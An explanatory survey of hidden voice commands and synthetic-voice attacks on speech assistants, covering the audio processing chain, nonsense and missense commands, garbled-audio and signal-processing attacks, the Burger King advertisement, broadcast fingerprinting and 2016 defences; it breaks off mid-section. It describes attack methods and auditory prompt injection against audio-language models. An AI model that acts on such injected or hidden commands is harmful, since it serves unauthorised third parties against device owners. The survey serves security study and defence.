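# Hidden voice commands and synthetic-voice attacks on speech assistants, and the limits of signal-level defences

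## How a speech assistant turns sound into action

A speech assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, is software that carries out spoken requests on a phone, smart speaker, car or computer. People use speech assistants to set timers, place calls, buy things and unlock doors. The software acts on sound that reaches a microphone, and that sound may not come from the owner, or even from a person. Security researchers have shown two broad ways to exploit this. One is the hidden voice command, a sound that an assistant takes as a command but that people nearby hear only as noise or music, or do not hear at all. The other is openly audible speech in a synthetic voice, sometimes a copy of the owner's. Many proposed remedies are signal-level defences, which are checks or filters that use only properties of the captured sound. They do not consider what the request means or whether the speaker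 has the authority to make it.

A request such as "Alexa, open the garage" passes through a chain of processing steps, and each attack or defence works at a particular step.

### From air pressure to samples

The voice crosses the room as a pressure wave. It weakens with distance, bounces off walls and mixes with other sounds, so the microphone never receives the original sound alone (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). Most assistants use a micro-electro-mechanical systems (MEMS) microphone, and *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Air pressure passes through holes in a fixed plate and bends a thin membrane next to it. The plate and membrane form a capacitor with a nearly constant charge, so each movement of the membrane changes the capacitance and produces a small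 electrical signal that follows the wave.

An amplifier enlarges that signal. A low-pass filter is then designed to remove frequencies above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kHz (20,000 cycles a second). But real circuits distort the signal slightly, and this microphone nonlinearity can turn some inaudible ultrasound into an audible-band signal before the filter can remove it.

Next, a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues say 44,100 measurements a second is typical for the hardware, but speech software works with fewer. Amazon's *SpeechRecognizer 2.3*, a specification for makers of Alexa devices, sets the rate at 16,000 a second (16 kHz), with 16 bits per measurement and a single channel.

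The sampling rate limits the frequencies that a digital recording can represent. A tone needs more than two samples per cycle to capture its rise and fall, so 16,000 samples a second can capture only sound below 8 kHz. Higher tones, if not removed first, are recorded as lower ones. A 9 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz can produce exactly the same numbers as a 7 kHz tone, and no software can later determine which of them was in the room. Engineers therefore filter out everything above 8 kHz before they sample at that rate or reduce a faster recording to it, which still leaves speech easy to understand.

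Research on these attacks often uses decibels and the signal-to-noise ratio. Decibels express ratios on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power and an increase of 20 means a hundred times. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of decibels by which the wanted sound exceeds the unwanted sound mixed with it. Researchers often use it to measure how stealthy an attack is, counting the original recording as signal and the attacker's addition as noise. Chen and colleagues caution that this measures how much the recording changed, not what a person hears.

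### What spectral features keep and discard

Recognition software seldom works on raw samples. It cuts them into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long according to Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition. For each frame a Fourier transform computes how strongly each frequency is present. A mel filter bank then pools neighbouring frequencies into bands that are narrow at the bottom of the range and wide at the top. The mel scale approximates the way people judge pitch, and a common formula for it is

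$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with the frequency $f$ in hertz. The first 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels, while the stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only about 138. Finally the software takes the logarithm of each band's energy, since hearing compresses loudness in a similar way. Many recognisers stop there. Others apply one more step, a discrete cosine transform, which condenses the bands into a short list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

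This processing preserves the broad shape of the spectrum, which identifies the vowel or consonant because it depends on the position of the tongue, lips and jaw. It discards phase, the relative timing of the different frequencies, and much of the fine detail. Human hearing is not very sensitive to phase either. In its 2017 account of the "Hey Siri" detector, Apple explains that the mel filter bank smooths away the texture that comes from the source of the voice, such as the random hiss of an "s" or the regular pulses of a vowel.

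A hundredth of a second of sound at 16 kHz holds 160 samples, but Apple's early voice-matching software described each frame with only 13 coefficients. Apple later doubled the number to 26 because the higher coefficients carry more of the information that distinguishes speakers.

Many different sounds produce the same or nearly the same features, which an attacker can exploit. As Chen and colleagues note in their 2021 survey, someone who knows the features of "open the garage" can search for another sound that shares most of them but that no person would understand.

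### From features to an open door

An acoustic model, nowadays a neural network, takes the features and assigns a probability to each possible speech sound or character in each frame. Frames are much shorter than letters, so the raw output can repeat letters. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, the word "lock" may come out as "llo-ockk". A decoder turns such strings into words, commonly with beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial transcriptions at each step and drops the rest. This finds a good transcription, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. A language model supplies the probability of word sequences, so the decoder can choose "open the garage" over "open the garbage" when a cough covers the middle of the word.

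Newer recognisers merge these parts into one end-to-end network that converts sound to text. Amazon's head of speech recognition told VentureBeat that this change let Alexa run full recognition on the device, whereas earlier versions needed models of many gigabytes on a server.

After transcribing speech, the assistant has to turn the text into an action. In the systems Zhang and colleagues described in 2017, developers had defined the accepted commands and their actions in advance, so the software only had to look up the command for opening the garage and send the instruction to the door. Alexa+, which Amazon introduced in February 2025 and has since opened to all its US customers, uses large language models instead. A router picks a model for each request, and the model can call outside services and devices, several in a row if needed. A mistaken or malicious transcription can therefore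 trigger a longer series of actions than it could in 2017.

### Wake words and speaker verification

Two checks come before most of this processing. Wake-word detection checks whether the sounds match the trigger phrase, and speaker verification checks whether the voice matches an enrolled user's (*Multi-task Learning for Speaker Verification and Voice Trigger Detection*, 2020).

Wake-word detection has to run all the time, so its first stage must use little power. On the iPhone of 2017, a low-power processor ran a small neural network that scored about 0.2 seconds of audio at a time against some twenty classes of sound. The software added up the scores along the sequence that "Hey Siri" should produce and compared the total with a threshold. If the total passed, a larger network repeated the test on the main processor. Apple's server could still cancel the request if the full recogniser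 identified the phrase as "Hey Seriously" instead.

Alexa also checks the wake word a second time, in the cloud. Under Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, the device sends the wake word along with the preceding half-second of audio, and the cloud service discards the utterance if it cannot confirm the word. Amazon skips this check when the user has pressed a button. In Alexa's follow-up mode, users don't repeat the wake word after the first request, so the software must work out whether a phrase is meant for it or comes from the television. Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows when you’re talking to her* discusses this problem.

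On devices that have it, speaker verification follows directly after the wake word. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2017 an Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. Once awake, both typically transcribed commands in any voice. Apple later extended Siri's voice check to the command. In the design for iOS 17, the software checks the voice once on the trigger phrase alone and again, more reliably, on the phrase and the request together.

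That change also distinguishes fixed-phrase from any-speech verification. With a fixed phrase, the enrolled and new recordings contain the same words, so they differ mostly in the voice and the room, and a second of sound may be enough to verify the speaker. But an attacker needs only those words in the right voice. Any-speech verification has to separate the voice from words the user never spoke at enrolment. It works better with longer samples, and it can also check the voice that speaks the command.

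Apple described its fixed-phrase method in 2018. The user says five phrases that begin with "Hey Siri", and a neural network converts each into a speaker vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for recordings of the same person. When a new "Hey Siri" arrives, with vector $v$, the phone compares it with the $n$ stored vectors $e_i$ and wakes if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v, e_i) > \lambda$$

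where $\lambda$ is a preset threshold. The phone adds accepted vectors to the profile until it holds 40. This helps the profile cope with kitchens and cars, but Apple's engineers acknowledge that enough wrongly accepted voices early on would corrupt it.

Any such test can wrongly reject the genuine user (a false rejection) or accept someone or something it should have stopped (a false acceptance). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, so a lower figure means a better test. On 200 randomly chosen users, Apple reduced its equal error rate from 8.0% to 4.3% by replacing a simpler linear method with a neural network.

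Those impostors were other customers saying "Hey Siri" in their own voices. The 4.3% is therefore no guide to how often the phone would accept a recording of its owner, or a clone. (Wake-word detectors have no equal error rate, incidentally: engineers count their false acceptances per hour and their false rejections as a share of attempts.)

### Models that take sound directly

Audio-language models are language models that take sound directly as input, so one network does the work of the acoustic model, decoder and interpreter. In earlier voice interfaces to language models, a recogniser turned speech into text, the language model answered in text, and a synthesiser read the answer out. This cascade lost acoustic information and added delay, according to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).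 Newer models still extract acoustic features. Some match these features to a fixed set of audio tokens, which the model processes alongside word tokens. Others use an adapter to map the features into the same numerical space as text, and some designs do both. Some commercial versions can also call tools directly from speech.

Google offers developers both a live audio model and a separate transcription model, which Fortin and Schaeff (2026) present in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. Diaz (2026), in *Got ideas?*, reports that Google is also preparing Gemini Live, which is conversational, for paying Google Home users.

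The microphone, filter and converter are unchanged and keep their weaknesses. There may no longer be a transcript that a separate program could check before the assistant acts. The design also allows auditory prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that a third party has placed in the audio.

### What an attacker may know and control

A claim about an attack means little unless it states what the attacker knows and has access to. Abdullah and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows every component of the target, from the preprocessing to the network's weights and the decoder, and a black-box attacker as one who knows only the target's task, such as transcribing English. Siri and Alexa are black boxes to outsiders, but an attacker can buy the same model of device and experiment on it at leisure, as Zhang and colleagues assume.

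An attacker can also build the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works against a different model too. Two surveys disagree about how well this works. Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks built by gradient-based optimisation almost never transferred, even between two copies of one system that they had trained with the same data, settings and random seed. They put this down to tiny random differences in how graphics processors compute. In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues report successful transfer from DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, to Microsoft's commercial service, and they attribute earlier failures to target phrases that the optimisation had imprinted too weakly. The working examples show that transfer is possible, but not how often an attacker can rely on it.

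How an attacker delivers the audio matters as much as what the attacker knows about the model. A file reaches the model intact, but an over-the-air attack passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. A faint perturbation (the sound an attacker adds to a recording to change the model's output) can be lost on the way. A smart speaker in a kitchen can only be attacked over the air, while file attacks are realistic against an assistant that accepts uploaded recordings or fetches audio from the web.

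Attacks also differ in how many attempts they need. Abdullah and colleagues list some that needed 10 or 15 queries to the target and others that needed hundreds of thousands. Making that many queries costs money and may alert the operator. An attacker who has the same model of device can make most of those attempts in private and play the result once in the victim's home. The hardest attack for any defence to stop is an adaptive one, whose designer knows the defence and builds the sound to get past it.

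### Three families of signal-level defence

Some signal-level defences filter the audio, lower its quality slightly or add something to it, to try to break the attack without disrupting ordinary speech. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Sok* that sounds built to fool feature extraction tend to stop working after such changes. *SUAD* (2025) adds a specially trained signal that suppresses inaudible commands while letting the user's own commands work, with success rates above 98% against three types of attack.

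Some defences check the sound for traces of an attack. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to distinguish commands sent by ultrasound from normal speech. However, an alert may come after the assistant has carried out the command, and switching off the microphone at each alarm interrupts normal use.

Liveness detection tests whether speech comes from a person present or from a loudspeaker. A good recording of the owner should pass speaker verification but fail a liveness test.

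These defences can also make false acceptances, when they miss an attack, and false rejections, when they block a genuine request. If a household gives twenty commands a day and the defence wrongly blocks 1% of them, the family will meet a refusal about every five days, even if no one ever attacks the assistant. This gives the manufacturer good reason to loosen the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

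## What makes a voice command hidden

Whether a voice command is hidden depends on the people in the room as well as the sound. A researcher who calls an attack hidden may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that listeners could not make out the words, that a louder sound covered them, that humans could not hear them at all, or that everyone heard them but nobody found them unusual.

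### Four kinds of hiding and how to test them

People can hear some hidden commands but cannot understand them. The garbled hidden voice commands that researchers published in 2016, for example, sound like a burst of noise or babble. To test whether a command is unintelligible, researchers play it to people who do not know the command and ask them to write down what they hear. The researchers also include a few clips of clear speech to check whether the listeners are paying attention.

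A louder sound can also mask a command, so that the command reaches the ear but the listener does not hear it. Researchers can compute a masking threshold, the level at which people would begin to hear each part of the added sound.

Other commands, such as those sent by ultrasound, lie outside the range of hearing. An ABX test can check whether people hear them. The listener hears sound A, sound B and then X, which repeats one of them, and must say which. If A is silence and B is the command, someone who hears no difference can only guess. Over 20 trials, a guesser gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the command was audible. A score near ten shows only that this listener heard no difference with that loudspeaker at that volume. ABX tests also suit masked commands, and they are strict because they let listeners compare the command with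 a clean version, which a victim at home doesn't have.

Finally, a command can be audible but go unnoticed because people are busy or take it for part of a song or conversation. Some attacks published in 2026 rely on this. Listeners would notice such a command at once in an ABX test, so researchers have to play it while people are doing something else and ask afterwards what they heard, starting with an open question. Each person can take part only once, because anyone who has been asked about hidden commands will listen for them next time.

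### Auditory masking

A loud sound raises the level that a quieter one must reach before people can hear it. The effect is strongest when the two are close in frequency, because they stir the same part of the inner ear. Hearing researchers divide the audible range into critical bands, each about 160 Hz wide near 1,000 Hz and wider higher up. In a simple model with round numbers, noise at a level of $L$ decibels in one band hides any tone below the threshold

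$$T = \begin{cases} L - 5 - 10d & \text{for a tone } d \text{ bands above the noise} \\ L - 5 - 25d & \text{for a tone } d \text{ bands below it} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the noise is at 60 decibels around 1,000 Hz. The threshold is 55 decibels in the same band, 45 one band higher, 35 two bands higher and 30 one band lower. A tone at 40 decibels would be easy to hear in a quiet room. With the noise playing, people would not hear it in the noise's own band or the next one up, but would hear it two bands up or one band down.

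To mask a command, an attacker must keep each frequency component of the perturbation below the masking threshold at that frequency, and must recalculate the thresholds as the music or speech changes. Masking continues for roughly a tenth of a second after the loud sound ends. MP3 encoders use similar calculations to determine which details of a recording they can store less accurately.

The calculation is based on a typical listener and the balance of sounds in the file. In a real room, a loudspeaker may weaken the frequencies meant to mask the command, and some people hear better than the typical listener. A listening test is therefore still needed to confirm the result.

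### A taxonomy based on what people hear

*Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface*, by the Oxford computer scientists Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, sorts attacks by what a listener perceives. Overt attacks use plain speech, so they work best when the user is distracted or away. In covert attacks, the listener perceives silence, noise, music, nonsense or "missense" instead. Nonsense sounds like speech but has no meaning. Missense is the researchers' word for speech that people understand as something unrelated to the command.

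The categories roughly correspond to stages of the processing chain. Silent attacks exploit how the microphone captures sound, while noise and music attacks exploit speech recognition. Nonsense and missense attacks can exploit either speech recognition or the interpretation of the transcript.

Silence corresponds to commands outside the range of hearing, noise and nonsense to unintelligible commands, and missense to unnoticed ones. Music is harder to classify because it may mask the command completely or leave it audible as a crackle that nobody remarks on. Distinguishing between the two requires a listening test.

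In the doctoral thesis *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) argues that categories based on perception will outlast changes in technology, and that every attack fits exactly one of them. The second claim is doubtful because the thesis's own experiments show that people hear the same sound differently.

### Nonsense words and Google Assistant

*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, published by Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith in 2019, describes a first, small experiment. The researchers started with the wake phrase "Hey Google" and six three-word commands. A program changed the opening consonants of each word to make rhymes and discarded any that were real English words, so "turn off light" could become "hurn zof yight". A speech synthesiser read the results aloud to a developers' version of Google Assistant, which let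 the team see the transcripts.

The recogniser could not label speech as meaningless. Given "voo terg spron" three times, it returned "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The language model, which normally repairs misheard words, can also help the attacker. Once the recogniser has accepted "hurn" as "turn", the model rates "off light" as a likely continuation.

When the team supplied the sounds as files, about 200 attempts produced 15 working versions of "Hey Google". About 2,000 more produced 15 working commands, three for each of five targets and none for "who am I". The researchers then joined every wake phrase to every command and played all 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four worked, but not reliably when replayed.

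Twenty native English speakers listened online to 12 of the successful sounds and two plain greetings. The 2019 paper reports usable answers from 17 of them, and the thesis from 19. All of these people transcribed the greetings correctly. Three recognised the command "turn on light", but nobody recognised "Hey Google" or any other command. Eight found no meaning in any of the nonsense, and others heard phrases such as "hands off the yacht".

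Bispham tried the files again six months later. Eight of the 15 wake phrases and eight of the 15 commands had stopped working, but 40 commands that had failed before now succeeded. Whatever Google had changed in the meantime had not removed the weakness.

In a larger experiment, Bispham replaced one word at a time, then combined only the replacements that had worked to alter commands more heavily. The success rate of fully nonsensical commands, again supplied as files, rose from about 1% to between 12% and 64% for most target commands, but "Turn light red" never worked with more than one word replaced.

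Bispham counts four successes in 40 over-the-air tests, all with commands that kept some real words. Six people were assigned to listen to each command. The thesis describes two of the four successes as fully covert, but four of the six listeners caught part of the meaning of one, and three caught part of the other. Listeners heard steadily clearer versions of the same command, which may have helped them. Almost no one understood the fully nonsensical versions, but none of those triggered its command over the air in this round. The results therefore suggest more danger for an assistant that accepts audio files than for a smart speaker that picks up sound in a room.

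### Unrelated sentences and Alexa

In the missense attacks described by Bispham and colleagues, the assistant can transcribe every word correctly and still misinterpret the sentence. The team built a mock banking service for Alexa, modelled on one from the bank Capital One. "How much ice-cream do I have" triggered the request for an account balance, and "She didn't clear off on my account" triggered the request to pay a bill. The service had learned each action from only eight sample phrases, so it was probably easier to fool than a commercial product.

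Bispham later tested Alexa itself on an Echo Dot speaker, targeting 21 "Easter eggs", joke commands for which Alexa has a prepared reply. Ten fluent English speakers wrote sentences that reused the words of each command in a different sense. Bispham had the sentences spoken from about two feet away and counted only those whose main words Alexa had transcribed correctly. Fifteen triggered the prepared reply and 132 did not, a success rate of about 10%. For instance, "Open the door, there's a pod in the bay" triggered the reply to "open the pod bay door".

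Two-thirds of the successful sentences reused all the main words of the command and added no others, compared with 23% of the failures. In a preliminary test, "buy a coin for a flip" put an item in the Amazon shopping basket.

These sentences are ordinary speech that a live person can say, so a signal-level defence has nothing to detect. But the attacker would have to say "Alexa" first, which people in the room might well notice. Bispham argues that they would miss the command because people rarely think of a word's other meanings when the context is clear, but doesn't support this with a listening test. The results are also weak evidence of how Alexa+ would respond, because it now interprets requests with large language models.

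### Replays, clones and accidents

A replayed recording or a cloned voice can be audible, since the deception is about who is speaking. An attacker can also impersonate the owner and hide the command at the same time, for example by sending a copy of the owner's voice by ultrasound.

Accidental activations have no attacker. In January 2017 a television presenter told viewers about a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse and biscuits through Alexa. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home*, several Echo speakers in viewers' homes then began placing the same order. The viewers heard the words but understood them as part of a news story.

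Bispham recounts a 2018 case that comes closer to a hidden command. An Alexa device misrecognised a word in a couple's private conversation as its wake word, and then other words as instructions to send a message. It sent a recording of the conversation to a colleague. Nobody in the room had recognised a command, so the command was hidden if perception is the only test, but nobody had intended it.

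### When hiding depends on the listener

Some noise-like commands become intelligible once the listener knows the words. For this reason, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, put samples of their commands online but withheld the text. Such a command still counts as hidden, because a victim doesn't know the words in advance. However, researchers have to collect listeners' transcriptions before revealing the text, and they cannot judge their own commands by ear because they already know the words. A victim who has learned the phrase from a news report may also recognise the command.

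A command in an unfamiliar language raises a similar problem. Suppose someone plays a German command to an assistant that accepts German, in the home of people who do not speak it. The command is hidden from the family but not from a visitor who speaks German, even though nobody has altered the sound. The family may still hear "Alexa" and realise that someone is giving an order, without knowing what it is.

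Bispham raises the possibility that people could hear a sound as speech in one language while a multilingual assistant takes it for a command in another. According to the thesis, this would be nonsense or missense depending on whether the listeners knew the language they heard, so the same recording could belong to different categories in different homes.

### The Burger King advertisement

In April 2017 Burger King released a television advertisement in which an actor said, "Okay, Google: What is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers within earshot read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Fortune (2017) reported that Burger King had recently replaced that line with advertising copy, and others soon edited it to list ingredients such as "rat and toenail clippings".

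Anyone watching could hear and understand this command, so it was not hidden. It was an overt attack in Bispham's terms, because the speaker's owner had not authorised the request and the advertiser had no right to make it.

About three hours after its release, the advertisement stopped working. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the speakers lit up but stayed silent, although they still answered people who asked about the Whopper themselves. Google had used the advertisement's own audio to block it, according to Business Insider's *Burger King is defying Google's attempt to stifle its latest ad*. In an informal test by The American Genius, a Google Home answered recordings of staff asking the advertisement's question in their own voices. The block therefore applied to the advertisement's recording, not to the question or to recorded speech in general.

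Burger King aired new versions of the ad that evening, during two late-night talk shows. Adland's *Burger King redubs "Connected Whopper" ad, triggers Google devices again* reported at least three, including one with a woman's voice and another with a very high-pitched voice. The speakers responded again. This was an adaptive attack on a signal-level defence, and an advertiser with a recording studio carried it out in less than a day.

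### Fingerprints of known broadcasts

Amazon faced the same problem with its own advertisements. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* points out that Amazon had described ways to ignore broadcast commands in a September 2014 patent, before it introduced the Echo. In 2019 VentureBeat explained the method Amazon was then using. It reduces a recording to an acoustic fingerprint, a string of bits that changes little when a television plays the recording in a noisy room.

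The software starts with logarithmic band energies, like those that speech recognisers use, and turns each block of two bands by two moments into one bit. In the 2002 method by Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker, on which Amazon based its own, the bit for band $k$ at time $t$ is 1 if

$$\bigl[E(t,k) - E(t,k+1)\bigr] - \bigl[E(t-1,k) - E(t-1,k+1)\bigr] > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. Haitsma and Kalker used the energy itself for $E$, while Amazon uses its logarithm. If the logarithms for the two bands are 7 and 5 at one moment and 9 and 4 at the next, the result is $(9-4)-(7-5)=3$, so the bit is 1. Turning up the television adds the same amount to all four numbers and leaves the bit unchanged. Two recordings match if a small enough fraction of their bits differ.

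Most Echo devices store a few fingerprints of advertisements that Amazon expects to be on air, and a match keeps the device from waking. Amazon's servers check each request against a larger collection. They also compare it with a sample of requests arriving from other homes at about the same time, to catch broadcasts Amazon did not know about. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast and examines it further.

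According to Fortune (2018), Amazon said this method could stop 80 to 90% of devices from responding to unexpected broadcasts. At that rate, if a programme woke a million devices, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond. The method also requires either having the recording in advance or hearing it from several homes at once, so it would not recognise a new recording that an attacker plays in one house.

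## Commands that people hear as noise

Speech recognisers, like Amazon's audio fingerprints, rely on a few coarse features of a sound. An attacker can rebuild a spoken command to keep those features but remove much of what a listener needs to understand it, so that it sounds like static or garbled speech. This was the first kind of hidden voice command that researchers studied closely. Most of the work dates from 2015 to 2021 and used the phones and recognisers of the time.

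### Different waveforms with the same features

CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much detail disappears. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, condense its feature extraction into one equation:

$$\mathrm{MFCC}(x) = C\,\log\bigl(B\,|Ax|^2\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is a frame of 410 samples. The matrix $A$ performs the Fourier transform, which gives 257 complex numbers, and squaring their magnitudes removes the phase. $B$ pools the results into 40 mel bands, and $C$ condenses the logarithms of those bands into 13 coefficients. Many different sets of 410 samples must therefore produce the same 13 coefficients. Because frames overlap, only 160 samples in each frame are new, but an attacker still has 160 values to adjust to match 13 coefficients.

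A frame of just four samples is enough to show the loss of phase. Its Fourier transform is

$$X_0 = x_0+x_1+x_2+x_3, \qquad X_1 = (x_0-x_2) - i(x_1-x_3), \qquad X_2 = x_0-x_1+x_2-x_3$$

and $X_3$ is the mirror image of $X_1$, with the same magnitude. Now compare a single click with a sound spread over the whole frame:

| Waveform | Samples | $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_3$ | Magnitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
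| Click | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Spread-out sound | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2, −2i, 2, 2i | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The factors of $i$ represent quarter-cycle phase shifts. A recogniser that keeps only magnitudes gets the same input from both waveforms.

Altering phase can make speech unintelligible, even though people barely notice a change of phase in a steady tone. Phase determines when the energy arrives within a frame, and recognisers use frames of 20 milliseconds or more, which is long enough for people to hear the difference. The altered stretches also no longer join smoothly, and Abdullah and colleagues point out that people hear such discontinuities as noise. An attacker usually doesn't know exactly where the recogniser's frames begin, so the altered speech's features are usually similar to the original's rather than identical.

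### The first attacks on phones

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues used this loss of detail to attack Google Now, then Google's phone assistant. (The title is a phrase that Google Now often mistook for "OK Google".) Their program extracted features from a recorded command, keeping as little detail as it could, and then turned the features back into sound. Since the features don't specify a complete waveform, this step filled the gaps with noise.

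The researchers then adjusted each candidate by trial and error, keeping more detail if the recogniser failed on it and less if a person could understand it. This black-box method assumes little about the target beyond its use of features like MFCCs.

The team made garbled versions of five commands, including one to send a text message and two to open websites. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates, and the team used feedback from outside listeners to narrow them down. The final versions all worked on a single Android phone, about 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room.

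For the listening test, the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to transcribe the sounds. More than 95% transcribed a clear "OK Google" perfectly. Answers for the garbled version included "cookie coo coo" and "ok cocoa". The researchers scored each answer by counting the speech sounds they would have to add, remove or change to correct it, then dividing by the number of speech sounds in the real phrase. The median score for the garbled "OK Google" was 1, the same as for a blank answer. Listeners did better on the commands to place a call or send a text, which were longer and gave more context. They also recognised "Facebook" more often than the name of the web comic xkcd.

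Carlini's team, which included all four of the 2015 researchers, repeated the attack in 2016 under harder conditions. They played three commands to an Android phone and an iPhone about three metres away in a conference room, with recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause in the background. The phones failed to recognise commands played from more than 3.5 metres away or at less than 5 decibels above the noise. The table compares the phones' results at 15 decibels above the noise with those of online listeners. A listener's answer counted as correct if it meant the same as the command.

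| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, garbled | Listeners, clear | Listeners, garbled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Across the three commands, the phones recognised 85% of the clear versions and 60% of the garbled ones. When there was little background noise, they often recognised 80% or more of the garbled commands.

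The attack on "call 911" failed as a hidden command, since listeners understood the garbled version more often than the clear one. The researchers had believed it was unintelligible, but they already knew the words. They suggest an attacker could avoid this mistake by testing candidate commands on strangers over several rounds. The phrase may also be so familiar to Americans that they could guess it after making out very little of it.

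### Building a command from the recogniser's own model

Carlini and colleagues also built a white-box attack on Sphinx. They first tried to reproduce the features of a spoken command using gradient descent, which changes a sound in small steps that each bring it closer to a target. This worked no better than the black-box method.

The researchers then stopped trying to copy the features of a particular recording. Sphinx represents each speech sound as three states that must occur in order, and many different features can fit each state. They searched instead for any sound that would take Sphinx through the right states. They also used about four frames for each speech sound, where ordinary speech might use a dozen. How long each state lasted made little difference to Sphinx, but people find such compressed speech very hard to follow.

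The resulting files worked when the team supplied them directly to Sphinx, but not over the air. They contained spikes too abrupt for a loudspeaker to reproduce. Making the optimisation avoid sharp changes was not enough, so the researchers also played and recorded each piece of the sound during the optimisation and corrected for the effects of the loudspeaker and room. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make.

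Sphinx recognised that command in 82 of 100 attempts, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and almost no background noise. Listeners produced 377 transcriptions of white-box commands, and the researchers judged only one to have the right meaning. They judged 74% of transcriptions of ordinary speech to be correct.

In another test, the team placed a white-box command between two clearly spoken phrases and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command. Most apparently didn't recognize it as speech, which is stronger evidence that the command was hidden than a failed transcription by someone who knows it contains words.

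Disguising the command as noise made the attack very specialised. The command suited one recogniser and one loudspeaker, and the over-the-air test covered half a metre in a quiet room.

### Attacks that use only signal processing

In 2019 Abdullah and colleagues made such commands without long optimisation or knowledge of the model. They started with a recording that the target already recognised and altered it in one or more of four ways: reversing very short stretches of the waveform in time, giving its frequencies random phases, adding high-pitched tones that the recogniser would filter out, and speeding it up. The first two work because the recogniser discards phase. The added tones may mask the speech for a listener, and speeding up the recording works because machines can follow faster speech than people can.

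The altered recordings, when supplied as files, worked on all 12 systems the team tried, seven of which were proprietary. Ten of the 12 were speech recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and each correctly transcribed every phrase in its test. The team could find a working sound for the proprietary systems in fewer than ten queries.

The other two were Microsoft speaker-recognition services. They matched every altered recording to the person who had made the original, so garbling the words need not prevent a system from recognising the speaker. The attacker would still need a suitable recording of the victim.

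The team tested seven of the ten speech recognisers over the air, with the loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. They tried four phrases on each of six recognisers, and 20 of the 24 attempts succeeded. The seventh, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its samples. One of the six, a version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi, had rejected the most distorted sounds, and the successes counted for it used milder ones. In all these tests, the team recorded the sound and gave the recogniser the recording as a file. They left out wake words, so the results do not show that the same sounds could wake and control a smart speaker.

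The team also did not run a listening test. They argued that online tests leave too much uncontrolled, such as listeners' age, hearing, first language and equipment, and that established research on hearing already explained why their sounds were hard to understand. The objection to online tests is fair, but a better-controlled test would have addressed it. The "call 911" result shows how badly researchers can misjudge how intelligible their own sounds are, so the 2019 study supports its claims about machines much better than its claims about people.

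In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the 2016 and 2019 methods over the air on five newer commercial assistants. Siri and Samsung's Bixby recognised none of the commands, and the others recognised at most three in ten. Cloud transcription services still recognised many of the commands when they received them as audio files.

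### The defences tested in 2016

Carlini and colleagues examined several defences, starting with a beep, vibration or flashing light whenever the device accepts a command. An attacker could cover a beep with a louder noise, but that noise might attract attention. Cancelling the beep with an opposite sound wave would be nearly impossible, because the attacker would have to cancel it at both of the user's ears and at the device's microphone. The researchers were more worried that users would get used to the signal and ignore it, as people do with other security warnings. A warning helps only if someone is there and can undo the action.

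The assistant could instead ask the user to confirm each command. A fixed spoken reply offers little protection, since the attacker can hide "yes" in the same way as the command. A random challenge is harder to answer in advance, so the team considered audio CAPTCHAs, which are recordings of distorted letters or digits meant to be easier for people to understand than for machines. They ran 50 challenges from each of two existing systems through Google's speech recogniser, which perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of those from Google's own reCAPTCHA and more than half of those from the other system. People found such challenges difficult.

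Neither of these defences inspects the signal. The team's third approach lowers the quality of the audio before recognition. Garbled commands contain barely enough information for the recogniser, so a small further loss should affect them more than it affects ordinary speech. The filter discarded random samples from each recording, and the team tested it on 16,440 normal recordings and 27,589 garbled ones.

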